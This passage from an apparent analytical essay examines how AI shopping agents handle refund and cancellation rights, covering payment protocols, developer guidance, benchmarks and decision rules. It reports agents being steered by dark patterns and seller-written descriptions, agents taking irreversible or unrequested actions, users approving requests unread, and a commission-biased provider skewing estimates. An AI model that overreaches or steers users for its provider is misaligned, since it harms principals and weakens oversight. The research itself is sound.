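Even a user who is present may sign refund terms without seeing them. AP2's sample order for $199 sneakers includes the text "30-day returns". The shop signs the whole order, and the mandate contains a hash of it, which changes if anyone alters the text. If the shop refused a return on day 20, the agent could produce that order as evidence. But AP2's sample confirmation screen, for a $150 rabbit, lists only the seller and the item's name, quantity, price and total.

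AP2 treats the signed records as evidence of what the user saw, but they are good evidence that the user saw the refund terms only if the screen displayed them. Otherwise, the hotel would have the traveller's signature on "no refunds" even though the traveller saw only a room and a price. Such a record would make the traveller's case harder to argue, regardless of who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

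### What shops tell agents about returns

An agent can't respect a refund condition without knowing the shop's terms. Google launched a related standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), with Shopify and several large retailers in January 2026. It covers the steps before payment, from searching a catalogue to checking out.

UCP's *Schema Reference* lets a shop attach return policies to a cart, a checkout and an order. These policies are optional, and each needs only a type, such as "return", and a human-readable description. More precise fields are possible, but an agent can't count on finding them. UCP has a field for the exact date on which a hotel guest's balance is due, but the last day to cancel may appear only in the description.

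Some of the design is good. A policy for one item overrides the shop-wide policy, so an agent can find out that a pair of boots is on final sale even though the shop normally takes returns. The order can keep a copy of the policies that applied at checkout, so the agent has a fixed text to use when tracking the deadline. The order can also record a refund and a store credit as different events, so a principal can see later which one the agent accepted.

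UCP handles refund terms least well in product search. Its standard filters are category and price, so an agent can search for products under €200 but not for refundable ones. The agent can mention refunds in a free-text note about what the buyer wants, which the shop may use to rank its results, but it then has to check the policies one by one. An agent short on time will compare products by the available filters rather than by their refund terms.

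Under UCP, a shop can make sure the buyer sees a term only by choosing to send a warning. A return policy's description doesn't count as a notice to the buyer. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the strongest kind of warning to appear next to the item it concerns, and the buyer's software may not hide it. Software that can't comply has to send the buyer to the shop's own page. On a literal reading, a hotel that attached such a warning to its €170 rate would bring an absent traveller back to the screen. The examples of warnings in *Checkout Capability* include allergens and energy labels, though, and a hotel that profits from non-refundable bookings has little reason to add its own warning unless the law requires it.

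UCP requires the user to complete each checkout by hand unless both the shop and the agent's platform support AP2 mandates. If they do, the shop signs the full checkout, and removing any part of it invalidates the signature, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*. A return policy written into the checkout is therefore hard to dispute later. But many shops will probably supply only a link to their refund page. The signature then covers the web address but not the page's text, which the shop can change at any time. An agent that buys based on a link should save a copy of the page.

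OpenAI's product feed, the file in which shops describe their goods for ChatGPT, also links to the return policy. According to *fulfillment and returns*, a guide by commercetools, which makes software for online shops, the feed requires this link and the number of days the customer has to return the item. An agent can immediately compare the number of days across a thousand shops, but it has to open each link to learn any other return terms.

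Shops can put very different refund terms behind that link. The shops below all sell the €100 boots from the refund formula, which may fit, pinch or be unwearable, with the same odds and €10 return cost as before. The first four shops are American and would all enter "30 days" in the feed. The last sells to a buyer in the EU.

| What the feed shows | What the policy or the law provides | Value of the right |
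|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Money back | €18.50 |
| 30 days | Money back, minus a €15 restocking fee | €12.50 |
| 30 days | Store credit only, worth half its face value to the principal | €6.00 |
| 30 days | Money back, except on sale items such as these boots | €0 |
| 0 days | No returns under the shop's policy, but a statutory right of withdrawal for 14 days | €18.50 |

An agent that used only the number would treat the first four offers as equal and the last as the worst. The error about the last offer isn't really the shop's fault, because statutory rights depend on where the buyer lives, whether they buy as a consumer and what they buy. A single feed for the whole world can't account for these differences, so the agent has to know some law.

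The fees and the store credit are easier to fix. Google's *Merchant return policy (MerchantReturnPolicy) structured data* describes a format that shops can already add to their web pages to give Google Search their return conditions, return methods, fees and refund options, along with a link to the full policy. Agents could read the same data on the pages of shops that have filled it in. Since agents still place most orders through ordinary web pages, this may help buyers sooner than any change to the protocols.

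### A withdrawal interface for machines

The withdrawal button that EU law now requires is designed for people. Busch proposes that traders also offer a withdrawal interface for machines.

An agent that can use a browser can usually press the button already, but some websites block automated visitors, and an agent can get stuck on a login page or click the wrong thing. With a standard interface, an agent wouldn't have to learn each shop's layout. The agent handling the tight boots could send the order number and the statement on day ten, get a dated acknowledgement within a second, and store it with the mandate and the order.

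A machine interface would need an equivalent of the button's confirmation step. AP2 allows new types of mandate, so this could be a withdrawal mandate that the principal approves on a trusted screen. Without a confirmation step, an agent could misread "I'm not sure about these boots" and return them before the principal had decided. For a principal who wants fewer interruptions, a standing permission such as "return anything I tell you doesn't fit" would probably be enough.

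Easier withdrawal also costs shops money. In the earlier lamp example, 20 returns among 100 buyers added €2 to everyone's price. If agents made returning easy enough that 40 people did it, the added amount would be €4. Under Busch's proposal, some of the extra returns would come from people who would otherwise have forgotten the deadline, whom the right is meant to help. Others would come from agents that ordered three lamps so the buyer could compare them at home.

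The proposal concerns the right of withdrawal, so it would not help with the €170 room, which carries no such right. Hotels could still offer the same kind of interface for contractual cancellation. A traveller who booked the €200 rate would then depend less on an agent navigating a booking site the night before the deadline.

### What developers tell their models

When neither the mandate nor the shop's data settles the refund terms, the outcome depends on the model's behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the guidance they give their models, but it has no specific rule for refund terms.

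Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, calls for special caution about "potentially destructive actions". It says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer causes long delays, it suggests that Claude keep working and make its choices clear and reversible. In the Lyon example, this suggests booking the €200 room, mentioning the €170 rate and letting the traveller switch. That is a sensible default for one booking, but a traveller who never answers such messages will overpay by €30 on every trip they were certain to take.

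A September 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, added detail on agents. Under the spec, a model should stay within a scope of autonomy that the user has agreed to, and take care with side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. A traveller who says "at most €200" has clearly agreed to the spending. The spec leaves the model to judge whether losing the refund is a further side effect that needs its own agreement, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

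OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) has the most useful numbers, although they are nearly two years old. OpenAI gave 100 tasks to an early version of Operator, a browsing agent it later merged into ChatGPT. This version had no safeguards, and it made 13 errors that affected something outside the chat. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were irreversible or potentially more serious, including an order for the wrong food. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before steps such as placing an order. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

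A high confirmation rate doesn't protect the traveller much if the agent's question leaves out the terms. OpenAI's test measured whether the agent asked, not what it told the user, so "Shall I book the Hôtel Bellecour for €170?" counts as a confirmation whether or not the agent adds "no refund if you cancel". A developer could just as easily score what the agent tells the user, for example by checking how often the agent mentions in its final question that the purchase can't be undone.

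### Experiments with AI buyers

Researchers have tested AI buyers in simulated shops since at least 2022, when Yao, Chen and colleagues built *WebShop*, where agents had to find and buy products that matched a user's instructions. Most of the 2025 experiments concern price, quality and manipulation, and better models have since replaced those tested.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, describes a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 agents for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and home repair firms. Each customer agent had a request, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers could then compare each customer's deal with the best one available.

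With ideal search results, the strongest models came close to the best deal. They did worse as the market grew, and every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality. This is worrying for refund terms because a hotel could open with its non-refundable rate and offer free cancellation only to agents that keep asking. An agent that accepts the first reasonable proposal would never see the flexible rate, so it couldn't tell the traveller about it.

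Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how product features affect agents' choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They showed agents a mock shopping page with several versions of a product. To isolate the effect of each feature, they randomly changed each version's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Agents preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences differed a lot between models. Agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose products that the platform endorsed. Position also mattered, though different models favoured different places on the page.

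They also let a seller's AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. Small wording changes sometimes considerably increased a product's share of sales. A hotel could likewise advertise its €170 room as "Best price, instant confirmation", which is accurate but doesn't mention refunds.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested web agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The designs steered agents to the unwanted outcome in more than 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so more capable models won't necessarily solve this problem.

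*SusBench* (2025), by Guo, Yuan and colleagues, is closer to the refund problem because it distinguishes between types of dark pattern. The researchers inserted these patterns into real websites and tested agents and people on 313 tasks. Both were most vulnerable to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and coped better with more obvious pressure. Booking sites can hide refund terms in these ways, by preselecting the cheaper rate or putting "non-refundable" in small grey type under a large price. A traveller who checks the agent's work on the same page may therefore miss what the agent missed.

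*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tests agents that work for an airline or a shop and have to apply the company's policy when a simulated customer wants to cancel a ticket or return an order. The best models of 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks, but newer ones do far better, so current agents can probably follow a written cancellation policy. Following a policy is a different skill from deciding beforehand how much a right to cancel is worth to the person paying.

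### An experiment that would measure the price of reversibility

No published study seems to have varied refund terms and measured what discount an agent will accept for giving up a refund. Allouah and colleagues' design could be extended fairly easily to do this.

The researchers would set up a mock hotel site with one room at two rates. The flexible rate stays at €200, and the non-refundable rate is between €2 and €90 cheaper. The agent is always told to book a room for at most €200, and it can read the traveller's calendar and email. These vary between runs so that the chance of cancelling is about 5% (the trip is for a sister's wedding), 15%, or 40% (a client hasn't confirmed the meeting).

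For each chance of cancelling, the researchers would look for the discount at which the agent takes the non-refundable rate half the time. That discount is the agent's implied price for the right to cancel. They could compare it with the refund formula, again valuing the trouble of cancelling at €5 and the room at nothing if the traveller can't go.

| Chance of cancelling | Discount at which a well-judged agent switches | Agent that sorts by price | Agent that always plays safe |
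|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €9.75 | Almost €0 | Above €90 |
| 15% | €29.25 | Almost €0 | Above €90 |
| 40% | €78 | Almost €0 | Above €90 |

The slope is more informative about the agent than any single row. A well-judged agent should demand about €1.95 more for each extra percentage point of risk. An agent that demands €30 every time appears correct at 15% but is ignoring the calendar. The benchmark would need to be adjusted for the agent's own booking errors, which make the right to cancel worth more.

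Six discounts, three levels of risk and two page designs (one with the refund terms beside the price, one with them behind a link) make 36 combinations. Fifty runs of each would give 1,800 bookings per model, with a standard error of at most about seven percentage points for each combination. Comparing the two page designs would show how much of an agent's failure to account for refund terms comes from not finding them and how much from disregarding them.

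A run in which the agent stops to ask the traveller shouldn't count as a failure. The researchers should record these runs separately, note whether the question mentioned the refund terms, and check whether the agent asked more often when the discount was close to the break-even point. Asking about a €2 discount on an uncertain trip wastes the traveller's time, since the flexible rate is obviously better.

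The same setup could test what happens after the booking. In some runs, the client would cancel the meeting three days before the hotel's deadline, and the researchers would check whether the agent noticed, told the traveller and cancelled the room in time. They could also have the hotel offer €220 in credit instead of the €200 refund. An agent that pays extra for free cancellation and then lets the deadline pass has wasted the traveller's €30, but it would still get full marks on a test that ended at the booking.

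## When to accept, ask or refuse

An agent that finds the room in Lyon at €170 non-refundable and €200 flexible can accept the non-refundable rate, ask the traveller, or refuse that rate and book the flexible one. Developers have to tell agents how to choose, and consumer groups, economists, AI companies and payment firms would probably suggest different instructions.

### Four rules

Under a consent rule, the agent may give up a right to reconsider only if the principal has agreed to lose that particular right. DECO, a Portuguese consumer organisation, comes close to this in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), which calls for explicit consent and human review of contracts that AI systems make with consumers. In *Delegating to Machines* (2026), a presentation for privacy professionals, Mathews, Radke and colleagues include waivers of legal rights among the acts that might always need a human.

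The best argument for the consent rule is that the right to reconsider protects a person's own second thoughts, and nobody else is well placed to say they won't have any. The strongest version of the rule allows consent in advance if it names the right. "Non-refundable hotels are fine for me" would count, but "use your judgement" wouldn't. Sellers have their own reason to like this rule. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* advises merchants to make sure that a human agrees to their terms, or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to accept them.

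Under a pricing rule, the agent treats refund terms as one more feature of a hotel booking, like breakfast or a sea view. It estimates what the right is worth to this principal and takes the offer that leaves them better off. Ben-Shahar and Posner defend something similar for the law, though not for software agents. They would let buyers and sellers bargain over much of the right to withdraw. The rule is attractive because the agent can treat a wedding guest and a traveller with an unconfirmed meeting differently without consulting either. It doesn't necessarily favour cheap offers, because a proper estimate allows for the agent's own mistakes and any pleasure the principal takes in having the final say.

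Under a keep-by-default rule, the agent may give up the right only if the principal could lose no more than a set amount as a result, say €25. The Lyon traveller could lose €170, so the agent books the flexible room. Anthropic's advice that Claude should make its choices reversible also supports keeping the right. The agent can apply this rule without guessing how likely the principal is to cancel. It needs only the largest possible loss, which it can read off the booking page.

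Under a mandate rule, the agent follows the conditions the principal set and doesn't apply its own views about refunds. Payment protocols such as AP2 tend toward this rule. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, does too, and tells providers to define an agent's authority precisely, including its discretion over conditions the user didn't specify. A principal can predict what such an agent will do, and a court can check afterwards whether it followed the conditions.

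The mandate rule is inadequate when the mandate leaves out something that matters. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. Similarly, "at most €200" doesn't cover refunds. The agent then needs another way to choose between two permitted rooms, and in practice it will often choose by price.

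### The argument for keeping the right

The case for keeping the right by default runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent knows the principal's interests only imperfectly.
2. A right to reconsider lets the principal correct the agent.
3. Keeping the right usually costs no more than a discount that the agent can see in advance.
4. So an agent that isn't sure should keep the right.

One objection to the claim about imperfect knowledge is that agents may know better than hurried buyers. A person booking a hotel on their phone while queueing for coffee probably doesn't count how many of their trips fell through last year, but an agent with access to their calendar can do so in a second.

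A traveller's calendar leaves out a lot that could change their plans. They may be waiting for a biopsy result, or about to break up with the person they are travelling with. Even an agent that knew everything the traveller wants today wouldn't know what they will want next month.

Models also seem to be bad at judging when they need more information. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions the longer they reasoned, and didn't adapt their questioning well to whether an answer would help.

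A simpler objection to the claim that the right lets the principal correct the agent is that the principal may not use it. The forgetful traveller from earlier cancelled only one time in nine when a trip fell through. For that person, acting alone, free cancellation on the Lyon room is worth at most €21.67 (a ninth of €195), even if the trip is certain to fall through, so it is never worth paying €30 for.

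So the argument only works for an agent that also tells the principal about the right and keeps track of the deadline. An agent that can't do this, perhaps because it stops running once it has paid, should be much more willing to take the discount.

The claim about cost is the weakest of the three, because small premiums add up over hundreds of purchases. Suppose a traveller books 20 rooms a year on the same terms as the one in Lyon. Fifteen of the trips have a 5% chance of falling through, and the other five have a 30% chance. An agent that always kept the right to cancel would give up €600 in discounts for rights worth about €439. The traveller would be €161 better off with an agent that always took the non-refundable rate. An agent that paid for flexibility only on the five doubtful trips would do better than either, because the rights on those trips are worth about €143 more in total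 than they cost.

The €25 limit avoids some of this waste by letting the agent accept final sales on cheap things, but it doesn't help with hotel rooms. Small losses can also add up, so a principal might want a monthly limit too. The rule also needs a ceiling on the premium. If the flexible room cost €350, the traveller would need a better than even chance of cancelling for it to be worth booking.

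Small concessions can also add up across buyers. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) describes a banking app that offers each customer a small one-time discount for permission to track their activity in other apps. Each customer may be content with the deal, but once enough of them accept, the bank could profit by far more than the discounts cost it. Similarly, if agents give up refund rights for any discount, hotels could shrink the discount for everyone, though refund rights are worth less to sellers than data.

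On balance, the argument supports keeping the principal's right to reconsider when the agent can't tell which trips are safe to commit to, though the obvious remedy in that case is often to ask the principal. When the agent can tell, keeping the right by default wastes money.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists have a standard way to value a question. The agent works out how well the principal would do, on average, if it made the best choice after hearing each possible answer. It then subtracts how well they would do if it made the best choice now. The difference is the value of asking, and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of the interruption. (The quasi-option value of the undeveloped valley was the same kind of difference.)

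Suppose the agent thinks the Lyon traveller's chance of not using the room is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. As before, the right to cancel is worth €195 multiplied by that chance.

| | 5% chance | 30% chance | Average before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the right to cancel | €9.75 | €58.50 | €34.13 |
| Gain from the €170 room compared with the €200 room | €20.25 | −€28.50 | −€4.13 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the flexible room, because the cheaper, non-refundable room would leave the traveller €4.13 worse off on average. If it asks and learns that the trip is nearly certain, it can book the non-refundable room instead, which gains the traveller €20.25. If it learns that the trip is doubtful, it books the flexible room anyway. The trip turns out to be nearly certain half the time, so asking is worth half of €20.25, or about €10.10.

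A minute of the traveller's time is worth about 33 cents if they value it at €20 an hour. Even if they would pay €2 to avoid the interruption, the agent should ask.

The value of asking depends on the discount. With only €5 off, the flexible room would be better at both 5% and 30%, and with €60 off, the non-refundable room would be better at both. In either case the answer wouldn't change the booking, so asking would be worth nothing. Asking is worth most, about €12.20, when the discount is about €34, because the agent then has no reason to prefer either room without an answer.

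In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language models. In one test, an agent saw which flights a user had chosen over five rounds and had to pick the best of three new ones. In another, it had to shop from deliberately vague requests, such as "buy a t-shirt". The agent could ask questions first, but each question lowered its score. Across 20 combinations of tasks and question penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

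Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it has acted, so their system weighs asking first against acting and fixing any mistake later. It calculated that asking often had no benefit when simulated users could easily correct an answer. Asking was more useful when they couldn't, though not always. In a test on household tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained in when to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

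In the Lyon case, the agent can book the flexible room immediately and then send the question: "I've booked the €200 room, which you can cancel until the 12th. If you're sure you're going, I can switch to €170." The traveller can answer that evening. If they are sure and the cheaper rate is still available, the agent books it and cancels the first room. An agent that booked the non-refundable room first couldn't recover the €170 if the traveller preferred the flexible one. Keeping the right to reconsider therefore makes the question less urgent, which is a better argument for the default than any of its premises about cost.

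The agent should also check whether it can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search old records, do other work, or queue a question for the person, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so an agent can't decide this from its own uncertainty alone. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

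For a single hotel booking, this mostly means looking for an email confirming the meeting before asking the traveller. If the agent is also planning the train and dinner, it can ask about the hotel early and work on those while it waits.

### Why people approve without reading

The calculation above treats every question as equally likely to get a considered answer, but people who receive many approval requests stop reading them. The best figures come from software development, where agents ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading the requests.

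In an experiment that Anthropic funded, researchers replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 professional testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for that automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a traveller with €170 at stake. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests, perhaps because plans are easier to understand than commands and come up less often.

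Requests for approval can fail to protect users when they are too frequent or unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and file systems, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. Similarly, an approval screen that shows a hotel and a price but no refund terms doesn't make clear what the user is agreeing to.

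Asking can do more harm than good when people approve without reading. Suppose the agent asks the Lyon traveller, "Book the €170 room? No refund if you cancel." A traveller with doubtful plans who says yes without reading loses €28.50 on average compared with booking the flexible room. If such travellers did this more than about 71% of the time, the agent would do better to book the flexible room without asking. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command.

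The agent can avoid most of this by phrasing the question so that someone who says yes without thinking keeps the right to reconsider: "Shall I book the €200 room, which you can cancel? If you're certain to go, it's €170 without the right to cancel." A yes books the cancellable room, which the agent would have booked if it hadn't asked. This wording slightly favours the more expensive option, but a person who reads the message can still easily take the discount.

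Agents can also save their questions for purchases that the principal can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from an action, and add stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery is difficult. A shopping agent that asked only about expensive, nonrefundable purchases would probably get more careful answers than one that also asked about small, everyday ones.

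Standing preferences further reduce the number of questions, but only if they decide some cases in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

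The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them up. The group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved each action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

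Most people may well treat refund rights the same way, choosing "ask me" from a menu and then tapping yes when asked. A more useful standing preference tells the agent what to do, for example "take the non-refundable rate if it saves at least 15% and the trip is confirmed in my calendar; otherwise keep free cancellation." For the traveller with 20 trips a year, this rule would settle nearly every booking without a question, provided the calendar is accurate.

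Few people will write such a sentence unprompted, so the agent could propose one after the traveller has made the same choice two or three times. The traveller should be able to see and change it later because, as Yan notes, a rule that suits one case may not suit the next.

### Six harder cases

The Lyon room is a fairly easy test because the agent has time to ask and a refundable alternative. The table shows what the agent should do under each of the four rules when the circumstances differ.

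| Case | Consent rule | Pricing rule | Keep-by-default rule | Mandate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert tickets, all final, principal unreachable | Wait, unless the request covers final tickets | Buy if the principal will probably go | Buy, since there is no right to keep | Buy |
| €5 film to watch tonight | Ask, unless the principal agreed earlier | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Twelve-month gym contract | Ask | Depends on how long the principal will stay | Take the monthly contract | Take the cheaper contract |
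| Hotel credit instead of a refund | Take the refund or ask | Usually take the refund | Take the refund | Depends on the wording |
| Room for which the hotel pays the agent's provider | Ask | Depends on an estimate that may be biased | Take the flexible room | Follow the conditions |
| Equipment for a business | Ask, or follow company policy | Compare the price with the risk | Take the offer with returns | Follow company policy |

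A principal asks for a ticket to a concert in June for up to €90 and then boards a ten-hour flight. Tickets go on sale at €80 and will sell out in minutes. All sales are final, with no right of withdrawal, so there is no right to reconsider that the agent could preserve. Doing nothing is also irreversible, because the principal can't buy a ticket once the concert has sold out.

If the evening is worth €130 to the principal and they have an 80% chance of going, buying the ticket gains them €24 on average, so the agent should buy it. The consent rule gives the wrong result if it requires separate approval, although its defenders could reasonably reply that anyone who asks for a concert ticket expects the purchase to be final.

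Neither confirmation nor a chance to object, two of the safeguards in the European Law Institute's model rules, does much for someone on a plane. Waiting for confirmation loses the ticket, and a two-minute chance to object is useless to a person who can't see the message. The agent should ask before the flight, when the principal gives the instruction: "These will be non-refundable. Shall I buy if I can't reach you?" If the principal had only written "see what's on in June", the agent should let the tickets go. (It also has to check that it may buy them at all, since the European Law Institute points out that legislation may restrict ticket bots.)

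**The download.** For a €5 film that the principal wants to watch tonight, three of the rules let the agent accept the loss of the right of withdrawal. Under the consent rule, the agent must ask first, which is legally safer because it remains unclear whether an agent can give the consent that EU law requires. But if the agent asked about every film, the principal would learn to tap yes out of habit, and the most they can lose is €5. One advance agreement covering cheap downloads would satisfy all the rules, though a court might not accept it.

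The rules lead to different decisions when the download is expensive and not urgent. Suppose the principal needs a €240 software package for a project that starts in three weeks. An agent following the mandate buys it today and waives the right to reconsider. An agent that puts a monetary value on that right, or keeps it by default, should notice that it can wait until the project starts. Waiting costs nothing if the price is stable, and it avoids an unnecessary purchase if the project doesn't happen.

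The principal writes, "Sign me up for the gym near the office." The gym charges €40 a month for a contract that can be cancelled at any time, or €32 a month with a twelve-month minimum, which commits the principal to €384. The €40 contract is cheaper for anyone who stays nine months or less.

Applying the pricing rule here requires a forecast, and the principal's own forecast is likely to be too optimistic, as the gym-goers' forecasts were in the earlier survey. But the principal may also be slow to cancel. A member who stops going after eight months but keeps paying for two more, as the New England gym members did, spends €400 on the monthly contract, which is more than the annual contract would have cost. The same member would pay €320 with an agent that noticed the missed visits and offered to cancel.

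Asking makes sense here because it takes only one question and the commitment is €384. The agent should include the break-even point in the question, since "Would you like to save 20%?" encourages the principal to overestimate how often they will go to the gym. If the principal would rather not think about it, the monthly contract is the safer choice, as long as the agent watches for missed visits.

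A hotel offers a traveller who has cancelled either a €200 refund or €220 in credit, valid for a year. If the traveller would spend either all of the credit or none of it, the credit is worth more only if the chance of using it is above about 91%. Few people are that sure of returning to a particular hotel. Keeping the refund is also legally safer, because the agent may have no authority to exchange it for credit.

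An agent under the mandate rule might still take the credit if its instruction was to "get as much back as possible". That would be right for someone who stays at that hotel every month. For a traveller who has never been to Lyon before, the agent could ask, but asking would gain at most €20, so it should just get the money back.

Suppose the hotel pays the agent's provider a 15% commission, but pays nothing if the guest cancels a flexible booking. The provider earns €25.50 from the non-refundable room whatever happens, and €30 from the flexible room unless the guest cancels. On average, it earns more from the flexible room when the chance of cancelling is below 15%, and more from the non-refundable room when it is above.

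The traveller's interests are almost exactly the opposite, because the non-refundable room is better for them below 15.4% and the flexible one is better above it. The commission therefore rewards the wrong booking for nearly every traveller. This is true for a commission of any size, as long as it is a fixed percentage of the price.

This is a serious problem for the pricing rule because a biased provider can skew the result without lying about the rooms. Estimating the traveller's chance of cancelling at 12% instead of 18% is enough, and it looks like an honest mistake. Pasquale and Carter worry about a similar bias in agents that screen privacy terms, because companies could promote lenient agents and app stores could rank strict ones lower. According to the European Law Institute's interim report, a provider would probably be misleading consumers if it advertised an assistant as independent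 while steering them towards the sellers that pay most.

Disclosure helps a bit, but a traveller who learns that the provider earns a commission still doesn't know which room the provider favours. The keep-by-default rule is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether the agent kept the right to reconsider. But it costs reliable travellers their discount, and it suits the provider at the time of booking. A clear mandate works better for a traveller who knows what they want. If the mandate doesn't cover the choice, the agent should show both rates with their refund terms and let the traveller choose.

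A café owner asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder. One shop charges €400 and accepts returns for 30 days. Another charges €380, but the sale is final. Because the owner is buying for the café, the EU's 14-day right to cancel doesn't apply, so they couldn't return the cheaper grinder just because they changed their mind.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the grinder doesn't suit the café. The owner could then sell it for €150 or return it at a cost of €20. This makes the right to return it worth €23, slightly more than the €20 discount. Under both the pricing rule and the keep-by-default rule, the agent would choose the first shop. A consent rule that protected only statutory rights would not cover this case, which is a good reason to apply it to contractual rights too.

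A chain with 300 cafés, by contrast, can average its losses over many grinders, and it knows from its own records how many it sends back. Asking questions is also more of a burden there, because one purchasing manager may have a dozen agents waiting for answers. The chain would do best to work out once what the right to return a grinder is worth, put the minimum discount for giving it up in its purchasing policy, and have its agents follow that policy like any other mandate.
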